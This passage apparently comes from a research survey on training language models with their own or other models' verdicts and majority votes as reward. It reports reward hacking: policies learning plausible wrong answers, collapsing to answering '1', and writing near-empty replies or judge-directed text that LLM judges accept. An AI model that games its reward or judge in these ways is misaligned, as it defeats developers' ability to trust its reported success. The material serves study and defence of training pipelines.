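If the policy had learned only the quirks of its own weights as a judge, an unrelated judge would catch the errors. Zhou had four other models judge the same answers without further training. The committee in the last row is Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and it accepts an answer only if all three do. All figures come from the seed with the least inflation.

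| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Correct answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the self-judge) | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 95% → 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% |
| Committee of three | 44% → 55% | 75% → 64% |

Every judge became worse, including Qwen3-14B, which is three and a half times the size of the policy. The effect transferred least to Llama. Llama's false-positive rate rose by nine points, and about half of its loss in discrimination came from rejecting more correct answers, which would be unexpected if the policy had simply become more convincing.

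The committee accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the table's run, only slightly fewer than the 57% that Llama accepted alone. It did worse in the other two seeds, and its average across all three was 65%. If the three judges had erred independently, the committee would have accepted about 497 wrong answers (47%) in the table's run instead of 581.

Zhou's explanation is that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of all wrong answers. If the judges were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but here they all accept 36.5% because they tend to make their mistakes on the same answers. If training then teaches the policy to write only plausible wrong answers, the committee accepts 73%. Zhou proves that acceptance also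 rises in this way under any rule where an extra vote in favour never turns an acceptance into a rejection, including a majority vote. The proof assumes that every judge relies on plausibility, so it doesn't cover a judge that runs code or looks up the answer.

Using the committee as the reward made matters worse. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that they jointly accepted rose from 41% to 73% across three seeds, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not part of this reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. Pombal and colleagues had found that committees correct some errors in fixed answers, but here the policy could adapt its answers to the committee.

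A single judge from another model family did somewhat better. When Llama judged the Qwen policy during training, the final gap was 0.40, compared with about 0.61 for the self-judge. Llama's rates on the untrained policy's answers imply a gap of about 0.33 before training, so much of the 0.40 may have been there already. This comparison is rough because the 0.33 and 0.40 come from different sets of questions.

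### Choosing the best of sixteen programs

A developer can also optimize against a judge without training, by sampling many answers and keeping one the judge accepts. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems, judge them itself, and keep a random one that it accepted. Hidden unit tests served as the held-out check. The model could reason for up to 24,576 tokens, so this experiment doesn't share the main weakness of the mathematics runs.

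The gap was 0.20 with one program per problem and 0.588 with 16 to choose from, although the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. Some of this increase in the gap is automatic. A judge that accepts nearly half of all programs will usually accept at least one of 16, so the judge's pass rate approaches 1 regardless of the programs' quality.

More surprisingly, selection brought almost no benefit. In a separate audit of single programs, this judge accepted about 88% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. At those rates, roughly 46% of accepted programs should be correct, well above 29%. Selection probably helped so little because the judge can distinguish problems the policy usually solves from those it usually fails, but can't distinguish correct from wrong programs for the same problem. Training on preference pairs needs the second ability, because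 both programs in a pair answer the same prompt.

The verdicts also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same 1,920 programs under two instructions, the gap was −0.106 with the strict one and 0.722 with the lenient one.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou tried to repair the mathematics judge by telling it to recompute the solution and to reject the answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. In the next test, the policy's answer stayed in the prompt, but the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and it accepted the policy's answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, which with 128 questions is probably a single accepted wrong answer. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time.

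Under this rule, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by arriving at the same wrong answer itself. This cannot happen more often than the judge makes a mistake, so if it writes its answer independently of the policy's,

$$\text{FPR}\le 1-s,$$

where $s$ is the judge's own accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong. Zhou puts $s$ at 0.93, which gives a ceiling of 0.07. The measured rate is lower still because two mistaken solutions rarely end in the same number.

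The recomputing judge exceeded that ceiling tenfold. Zhou concludes that seeing the policy's answer influenced the judge's own solution, and calculates that this solution must contain at least 1.2 bits of information about the answer. The calculation holds only if the judge solved the problem before comparing answers. The standard judge could write at most 256 tokens, so it may often have scored the answer without solving the problem.

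Room to reason may therefore explain part of the improvement. In a variant without the policy's answer in the prompt, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge, compared with 21% as a policy that had to answer at once, so the judge must have reasoned much more freely. In the later experiments with Gemma, the judge that solved the problem itself had 2,048 tokens and reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge again had 256 tokens. Giving an ordinary judge the same room to reason would show how much of the gain comes from answering first.

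The variant that hid the policy's answer worked about as well on the full test set, accepting 97% of correct answers with a false-positive rate of 0.010 to 0.012. Zhou then used this variant as the training reward. Over three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy again stayed flat.

On code, the benefit depended on the judge's ability. When the judges had to commit to a solution before judging the 1,920 programs, the gap after selecting from 16 fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong, and a wrong solution is a poor standard for judging a program. By the formula, a judge that solves 30% of the problems has a ceiling of 0.70, which is hardly any protection. In this case the judge was also the model that had written the programs, so its own solutions may have contained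 the same mistakes.

This seriously restricts self-rewarding training, because a problem that is too hard for the policy is usually too hard for the self-judge as well. The mathematics runs avoided this only by letting the judge reason and forbidding the policy to do so. When both can reason equally well, the judge's answer is just another attempt by the same model, much like one vote in a majority-vote reward. The rule also needs answers that a program can match, which excludes most open-ended tasks.

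### Gemma and Llama as policies

Zhou repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five seeds and 256 test questions each. In three seeds, the pass rate rose from 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 while accuracy stayed near 0.24. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly and the false-positive rate did not rise. The three runs with inflated pass rates also produced much longer answers, with 40% to 44% cut off at the token limit, up from 14% before training. Gemma therefore seems to have a different weakness as a judge from Qwen, since the wrong answers Qwen accepted were short.

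The two runs without inflation show that a single clean run is weak evidence that a self-judge is safe. When Qwen3-4B solved the problems and supplied the reward for Gemma, the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.005 in all three seeds that Zhou tried, including two that had inflated under Gemma's own verdicts. Because that reward came from another model family, this result doesn't test self-judging.

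With Llama-3.1-8B as policy and judge, the pass rate and accuracy also diverged, but less. Before training, Llama had accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, so the policy had fewer accepted errors to learn from.

The evidence all comes from one author's preprint on models with at most 14 billion parameters. The mathematics runs used 128 questions a round, and in most runs the policy could not reason. The large false-positive rates on LiveCodeBench, where the policy could reason, are the best evidence that this setup did not cause the problem, but those measurements involved no training.

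### Runs in which the same kind of reward raised accuracy

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (2025), later retitled *RLSR*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues reported that a language model can learn mathematics from its own verdicts. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO on the verdicts of a frozen copy of the same model. The judge saw the question and the final answer but not the reasoning, which the policy might otherwise have used to persuade it.

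Their first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. They tried four judge prompts. With three of them, the policy learned to exploit the judge, which then accepted many more wrong answers while the true score diverged from the reward. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20% over its starting level, as much as a policy whose reward came from a program that checked the arithmetic. However, the researchers had developed that prompt step by step to reduce false positives, which they measured with the program, so the choice of prompt depended on the program even though the final run was trained without it.

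In a second experiment, on simple integrals with known solutions, the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates were both about 10%. The model could solve 54% of the integrals at the start, once the researchers allowed for badly formatted answers. With these numbers, the formula for the pass rate gives 0.53, so the gap is almost zero. TPR minus FPR is 0.8, compared with 0.31 in Zhou's main run. This difference in judge accuracy probably accounts for much of the disagreement between the two papers. Checking a Countdown solution takes one line of arithmetic and checking an integral only requires differentiating it, but the only reliable way to check a word problem is often to solve it again. Even so, the false-positive rate on integrals rose gradually during training.

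Simonds and colleagues also had the model write 9,000 practice problems, all variants of questions from the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. After this practice, its score on the same exam rose by 8 points to 43%, one point more than GPT-4o's. That gain amounts to less than two problems on the 20-problem exam. A policy judged by GPT-4o instead of by itself gained more, rising from 50% to 67%.

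Rentschler and Roberts (2026) offer a closer comparison with Zhou's runs in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, but used the base version, which has had no instruction training, and let it write out its solutions. The model then read its own solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes". They trained it with a variant of GRPO that compared six solutions at a time. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% in six trials, almost exactly as fast as with exact match as the reward.

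Both papers began with a policy that was usually wrong and a judge of the same size, but accuracy stayed flat in Zhou's and tripled in Rentschler and Roberts's. The controls suggest that the difference lay in how much ability training could bring out. Exact match also brought Rentschler and Roberts's model above 90%, but it added only three points in Zhou's setup. Low accuracy leaves room for a large gap, but it doesn't determine whether the verdicts will be useful.

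When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well beyond the point where accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" or repeated the final answer many times. Zhou's ceiling is therefore only limited reassurance about a high-accuracy policy. A model's gap can be at most 0.10 while its accuracy is 90%, but the ceiling rises as accuracy falls, and training on verdicts can make accuracy fall.

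A committee of the policy itself and three frozen models from other families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the correct answer did prevent it, even for only a small share of questions. Accuracy remained stable when the judge saw the answers to 10% of questions and declined slightly at 1%. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few were enough. A judge that has the correct answer may give a wrong one a probability of 0.0001, and so a reward of −9.2, whereas raising an ordinary judge's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1. Because this version of GRPO does not rescale rewards within a group, a few such penalties can outweigh many small gains.

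Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe the same rise and fall in Google DeepMind's work on competition mathematics. Policies trained directly on a judge's verdicts improved briefly and then got worse in every setup they tried, while the reward kept rising. Adding a second model that criticised each solution before the judge decided raised the peak accuracy, closing about 45% of the gap to training with the correct answers, and accuracy then levelled off instead of falling. But the critic also learned to pressure the judge with capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws, and accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of the critic's visible argument.

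## Reward from agreement among a model's own answers

A policy can supply its own reward without acting as a judge. In majority voting, the policy answers the same question many times, and a program extracts the final answers. Samples that end in the most common answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. A softer version rewards each sample by the share of samples that agree with it. Confidence rewards are higher for samples the policy was more confident in. One variant, self-certainty, measures how strongly the policy's probabilities for each next word concentrate on a few options.

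These rewards resemble self-preference because they favour answers the policy is already likely to give. Wataoka and colleagues found that several judges favour text that is probable under their own weights. A confidence reward does this by design, and a majority vote does it for the final answer. GRPO's centring does not remove this bonus for typical answers. Neither reward is self-preference in the strict sense, because neither compares the policy with another author. Majority voting does prevent longer or more confident solutions from earning extra reward, because only the final answer counts.

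The most common answer among many samples can be much more likely to be right than a single sample. Suppose a policy solves a question in 40% of its attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%. A vote among 32 samples will almost always be right, even though most of the samples are wrong. But if one wrong answer appears in 50% of attempts, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick it.

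### Early gains and a single answer to every question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested whether majority voting can sustain a long training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on 16 questions per update with 32 answers to each. Their algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same question, much like GRPO without the scaling step. They used 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past rounds of the American competition AIME, and 17,398 harder competition problems known as DAPO. For each set, they trained once with votes as the reward and once with the true answers. They measured held-out accuracy on three other competition exams.

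On the MATH and AIME problems, training on votes among the model's own answers worked about as well as training on true answers, and accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. On DAPO, training on votes also kept pace at first. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final accuracy from training on true answers, and then collapsed while the other run kept improving.

As accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the starting model. After 1,200 updates, it answered the sampled questions with a few unrelated words followed by the number 1. This earns the full reward because when all 32 samples answer 1, they all match the vote. The reward does not depend on the question, so a policy that gives the same answer to every question is optimal. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse, and a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed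 on DAPO too.

The policy did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, without their answers. It soon gave the same answer to a question nearly every time, so the advantages fell to about zero and learning stopped. Accuracy stayed high, but only slightly above that of a simple vote among the untrained model's answers. They conjecture that a large training set keeps supplying questions on which the policy's answers still differ, and that giving every question the same answer is the easiest way to remove those differences.

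They found several ways to avoid or delay the collapse on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same update on every test set, so a labelled sample of 1% of the problems, about 170, was enough to find the stopping point.
- **Fixing the votes in advance.** When the untrained model supplied the majority answers once and for all, training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
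- **Training on easy problems.** On the easiest third of DAPO, three passes produced no collapse, and accuracy was comparable to training on the whole set with true answers. The researchers could pick out easy problems without labels, by the size of the majority.

Training on easy problems may only have postponed the collapse, which the researchers note could still occur with longer training. The samples soon agreed about 90% of the time on these problems, which left little to learn from. Stopping early is the most direct remedy, but choosing when to stop requires the true answers that majority voting is supposed to replace.

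### Models that gain nothing from votes

The early gains also depend on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. With 1,024 training questions, majority voting improved only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on mathematics and science. The more general Qwen2.5-3B gained on science at first but collapsed after about 500 updates, as the policy converged on a single output, which maximised agreement. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

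The test favored the votes in one respect. The researchers used the true answers to keep only questions that the model solved in at least one and at most 15 of 16 attempts, which removed the questions on which a vote could never be right.

Rahman and colleagues blame weak preparation before reinforcement learning. In the Llama runs on mathematics, a language model judged that many correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them. After they trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with full reasoning, the model could learn from majority votes. Training it on the same text and then on final solutions without the reasoning did not help.

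### Eight samples and a wrong majority

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and the policy's eight samples contain four answers of 15, three of 12 and one of 18. Majority voting gives a reward of 1 to the four samples with the answer 15 and 0 to the rest. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so GRPO gives the samples with the wrong answer 15 an advantage of +1 and all the others, including the correct ones, an advantage of −1.

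Suppose these shares are the policy's actual probabilities, each update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5, and 15 keeps winning the vote. The probabilities then change as follows:

| Updates | 15 (wrong) | 12 (correct) | 18 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| 3 | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| 4 | 84% | 12% | 4% |

The average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.84 while accuracy falls by two thirds. If the reward had been based on the true answer, four updates of the same strength would have raised accuracy from 37.5% to 75%.

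The result of the vote also becomes harder to change. With the original probabilities, a vote among eight new samples would pick 12 about a third of the time, if ties are broken at random. After four updates, the chance is below 1%. GRPO's scaling strengthens this effect, because once six of the eight samples give 15, the other two each get an advantage of −1.73. When all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the wrong answer stays.

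### Measuring the self-confirming loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* defines three measures of this process. For a group of $G$ answers, let $r_i$ be the reward an answer receives, $r_i^*$ the reward it should receive (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), and $\tilde r_i$ the reward it would receive from its own policy's answers alone. The first two measures are

$$\rho_{\text{noise}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i-r_i^*|,\qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}}=1-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i-\tilde r_i|.$$

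In the example, the vote wrongly rewards four answers and wrongly denies reward to three, so the noise is 7/8, or 0.875. It rises to 0.96 by the fourth update. The coupling to the policy, $\rho_{\text{selfbias}}$, is at its maximum of 1 because the policy's own vote is the whole reward.

The third measure captures whether the errors favour wrong answers:

$$\rho_{\text{symbias}}=\frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}}-\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

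FN is the reward withheld from correct answers, FP is the reward given to wrong ones, and $p_t$ is the share of answers that are correct. The second fraction is what FN/FP would equal if correct and wrong answers had the same error rate. A negative result means the errors are skewed towards over-reward.

On the eight samples alone, the measure is 3/4 − 3/5 = +0.15, which would count as under-reward. When the vote elects a wrong answer, the measure cannot be negative on a single question, so the skew appears only when questions are pooled. If the policy also answers a second question correctly in six of eight samples, the vote makes no errors on that question, but the correct share across both questions rises to 9 in 16 and the measure becomes 3/4 − 9/7 = −0.54.

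To separate the three effects, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on generated arithmetic problems and added controlled errors to the true rewards. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of noise, over-reward did more harm than under-reward. Strong coupling amplified the answers the policy already tended to give, which helped when the most common answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

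They then corrected some of the errors in an ordinary majority-vote run, which reached 57.6% accuracy without corrections. Removing half of the undeserved rewards raised this to 83.1%, and removing all of them raised it to 96.0%. Restoring every reward wrongly withheld from correct answers raised it to only 74.8%. The example suggests why removing undeserved rewards helped more. If the four samples that answered 15 lose their reward, all eight get 0 and the question stops affecting training. If the three that answered 12 are rewarded as well, the policy learns to favour 12 and 15 equally.

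Correct minority answers also disappeared in the arithmetic runs. After training on votes, the policy's accuracy per attempt rose from 41.5% to 57.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.2% to 60.2%. If the trained policy solved a problem at all, it almost always did so in most attempts.

### Voting with several policies

The proposed remedy trains several policies at once and pools their answers before the vote. The policies start from the same model but train on different parts of the question set, so they come to behave differently. The reward mixes the pooled majority vote with the softer share-based reward and gives the vote more weight when the policies are confident. Updates also use fewer copies of the majority answer when the policies disagree. After training, the researchers merge the policies into one model, so running it takes no more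 compute than before.

In the example, a second policy might answer 12 in five samples, 15 in two and 18 in one. Of the 16 pooled samples, eight say 12 and six say 15, so the vote is now correct. Under the pooled vote, the first policy's coupling falls from 1 to 0.125, since seven of its eight rewards change. Pooling does not correct a mistake that both policies make, and policies that start from the same model will share some mistakes.

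The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six sets of competition problems after training on DAPO, and the smaller model's accuracy on arithmetic. The ensemble's two policies together write as many answers per question as a single policy does in the DAPO runs.

| Reward | Competition problems | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 41.5% |
| Judge's verdicts | 13.4% | 48.3% |
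| Share of agreeing answers | 27.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 57.4% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 33.7% | 60.4% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | – |
| Ensemble | 37.5% | 69.2% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 93.2% |

Co-rewarding (Zhang et al., 2025) also bases its reward on agreement, and it was the ensemble's strongest rival on the competition problems. On general knowledge questions, the ensemble scored 55.1%, only 0.3 points above Co-rewarding's 54.8%. Using true answers for the reward gave 56.4%.

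The ensemble comes close to training with true answers on the competition problems but stays far behind on arithmetic. With four policies, it reached 71.5%. The researchers describe this as 14.1 points above the best single-policy method, but that is its lead over single-policy majority voting, and its lead over Intuitor is 11.1 points. Most of the improvement comes from pooling the votes, since four policies with a plain majority vote reached 67.6%. The noise measure alone is not a reliable guide to performance. In the example, the soft reward has less noise than the vote (0.5 compared with 0.875), yet it did worse on the competition problems.

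### When wrong votes cancel

The eight-sample example considers one question in isolation, but in practice each update combines the gradients (the directions in which each question pushes the model's weights) from many questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a wrong vote therefore matters only if it pushes the weights in the same direction as wrong votes on other questions.

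They write the update from majority votes as

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}}+E_\perp,$$

where $G_{\text{true}}$ is the update that true answers would have produced from the same samples. The number $\beta$ is the fraction of that update which the votes fail to deliver, and $E_\perp$ is the part that points elsewhere. A positive $\beta$ mostly slows learning, while a large $E_\perp$ misdirects it. Unrelated errors largely cancel over a large batch, as noise in a judge's scores does. Correct votes share a direction, so their combined signal outgrows such errors as the batch gets larger, however many votes are wrong. If the errors also share a direction, some misdirection remains at any batch size.

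Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing the gradient of every answer and reweighting it under different rewards. At the start of training, the gradients from true answers were clearly aligned across questions, but the errors from majority votes were about as unrelated as those from a random reward. The next table gives the estimated cosine between each reward's expected update and the true one for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and sampling error can push estimates slightly above 1.

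| Reward | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.997 |
| True answers, 20% of rewards flipped at random | 1.011 |
| True answers, 20% flipped according to answer length | 0.287 |
| Learned reward model | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 0.902 |
| Answer length | −0.415 |

The two rewards with 20% errors differ only in the pattern of their errors. Confidence rewards fall short because they favour confident answers on every question. Correcting Intuitor for length raised its cosine to 0.969 here, but the corrected version reached only 0.76 to 0.79 on two instruction-tuned Llama models. The cosine for majority voting stayed at 1, within the margin of error, on all five Qwen and Llama models.

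A question with a wrong majority answer, like the one in the example, can therefore still improve during training. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority, and the researchers estimated that the update still raised expected accuracy on 82% of them. After 20 updates on majority votes, the model also gave a correct majority answer to 13 of 66 difficult test problems on which its majority had been wrong. It had not trained on those problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

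The comparison covers only questions on which some samples were right and others wrong. When every sample is wrong, scoring against the true answers produces no update, but a vote still rewards one of the errors. Including all 256 questions in the batch barely changed the estimated direction but raised the misdirected part from 0.43 to 0.75 of the true update's length.

Training with votes and training with true answers produced different models, even though the update directions were equal at each step. After 20 updates on MATH-500, votes had raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 points and true answers had raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of a majority vote among 64 samples rose by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with true answers. The training runs used one model and lasted 26 updates, and the run with votes became erratic after about 15. Over the nine updates that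 the researchers tracked, errors from votes accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to work when a model's mistakes are specific to individual questions, the batches are large and varied, and the votes come from the current policy. At update 20, votes from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current policy, but they produced only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for current votes. This need not contradict the stable runs of Shafayat and colleagues, because smaller updates in roughly the right direction can make training slower but still safe.

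Majority voting should fail when misconceptions are widely shared or questions are repeated. Rahman and colleagues' runs used each of 1,024 questions about 31 times, over 500 updates of 64 questions each. One of the models that failed in those runs, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had a cosine of 0.997 for majority voting at the start, so a good first update is weak evidence that a long run will succeed.

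The collapse on DAPO began within the first pass through the data, so repetition can't explain it. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per update, while Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal starts to dominate at roughly 40 to 50 questions per update for Qwen3-4B-Base. The small batches may have contributed, though successive updates also average out errors and the two studies used different models. Once a policy begins to answer 1 to unrelated questions, its wrong votes favour the same answer, and larger batches can no longer cancel them.

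## Near-empty answers that judges accept, and which of them training finds

Training on majority votes can collapse because a vote does not compare answers with a solution. A judge that has the correct answer can make that comparison, but it can still be fooled. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many such judges accept nearly empty replies, and that a policy can drift into writing them during training. These replies do not attempt a solution, unlike the plausible wrong answers that Zhou's policy learned to write.

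### Judges that have the correct answer

Zhao and colleagues found the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, the policy's reply and the correct answer, and its yes-or-no verdict was the reward. During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers tested the trained policy on 5,000 other questions, it answered 94% with the same two-word heading and nearly all the rest with a sentence that introduced a step-by-step solution but gave none. The judge accepted about 90% of these replies.

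To find out how common the weakness is, they tried ten near-empty replies on judges from several developers, using five sets of questions. Some replies were just a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were a short phrase that normally opens a solution, in English or another language. The table shows each judge's average acceptance rate and its highest rate for any one reply on any one question set.

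| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge and hardened | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The rates also depend on the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of these replies on a set of mixed subjects but 28.2% on competition mathematics.

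Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted far more near-empty replies than those with 7 and 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution, so that the policy's reply hardly matters. In support of this, the false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH when the question was left out of the prompt. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete. A judge may also need the question on this dataset to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

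The prompt's wording probably also explains a conflicting result. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested the same 72-billion-parameter judge with a wider range of empty or deceptive replies, and it accepted only 1.2% of them on average. Their prompt left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense.

Having the judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce false positives. It cut the false-positive rate from 51.4% to 5.3% for Qwen2.5-72B on mixed subjects, but raised it from 12.8% to 87.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K.

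Zhao and colleagues had more success with training. They started from 160,000 examples of answers with verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B and added 20,000 new ones, each containing only the first sentence of a GPT-4o-mini solution and labeled "no". A Qwen2.5-7B judge trained on the combined set accepted almost none of the ten replies, although none of them were in the training data. It also agreed with human annotators on ordinary answers as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the original examples, since a Qwen2.5-7B judge trained only on those already had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%. The new examples mainly removed the remaining false positives. These tests used fixed replies, so they don't show whether a policy trained against the final judge would find some other reply that the judge accepts.

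### Acceptance and production

A judge can accept near-empty answers without the policy learning to exploit this. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a program to compare answers and a small judge to re-examine the answers that the program rejected. In one run the judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. In another it was a version of the same model that they had fine-tuned for judging, which was more accurate on a fixed set of answers. After about 450 updates with the fine-tuned judge, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's marks for the same answers fell, and the policy was writing single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. The policy did not exploit the original model, even though that model accepted replies consisting of empty symbols 23.6% of the time.

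Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simple explanation. Training can reinforce a flawed kind of reply only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates by the number of responses in a training step:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of rewards given to the pattern per step at the start of training.

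One run shows why it matters both how often the judge accepts an answer and how often the policy writes it. The policy wrote 256 responses per step, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged them. The judge accepted a short opening phrase more often than a lone symbol, but the policy wrote the phrase less often.

| | Lone symbol | Opening phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's responses | 2.46% | 0.66% |
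| False-positive rate | 69% | 86% |
| Exposure | 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69 ≈ 4.3 | 256 × 0.0066 × 0.86 ≈ 1.5 |

At first, the symbol earned nearly three times as many rewards per step as the opening phrase, and the policy began exploiting it at step 40. Use of the opening phrase began rising quickly at step 50, and by the end of the run the phrase had replaced the symbol.

The reversal happens because GRPO scores each answer relative to its group's average. At first, the judge accepted only about a fifth of the policy's responses, so both patterns scored well above average. Once the symbol fills most of a group, the average acceptance rate approaches the symbol's own 69%, and the symbol no longer gains, while the opening phrase, accepted 86% of the time, still does. Exposure therefore predicts which flaw a policy exploits first, but the judge's false-positive rate matters more for which flaws it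 exploits later. In all six runs where a second pattern became common, the judge accepted it more often than the first.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives a similar account, based on training a policy for 150 steps against checkers deliberately weakened in four ways. Three of the four weaknesses caused problems. The paper concludes that policies exploit a checker's leniency only towards behaviour they can reach.

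### Thirty-six runs with planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They used seven judges, ranging from 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, all of which had access to the correct answer. The judges' verdicts were the only reward. As a held-out check, a program compared the trained model's answers with the answer key.

The study covered 14 reply patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. They include symbols, gibberish, bare claims that the answer is correct and text that imitates instructions to the judge. The policy almost never wrote any of them on its own, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by these patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers varied its share across starting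 policies so that its frequency did not depend on how often judges accepted it. To measure how often each starting policy wrote each pattern, they sampled 4,000 of its responses to hard problems and 4,000 to easy ones. They also tested every pattern on the judges with 471 problems.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, three starting policies and two difficulty levels, hard and easy. Nine runs used the other three judges on hard problems, and three control runs had no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test answers that used it, were wrong and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

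In all 12 runs where the policy exploited at least one pattern, the first one it exploited was the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in six of the runs and was the one the policy wrote most often in two. In five runs it was neither. This can happen when the most common pattern is rarely accepted and the most accepted pattern is rare. For example, if three patterns make up 4%, 1.5% and 0.3% of responses and the judge accepts them 20%, 70% and 95% of the time, their exposures are 2.0, 2.7 and 0.7, so the second pattern has the highest exposure.

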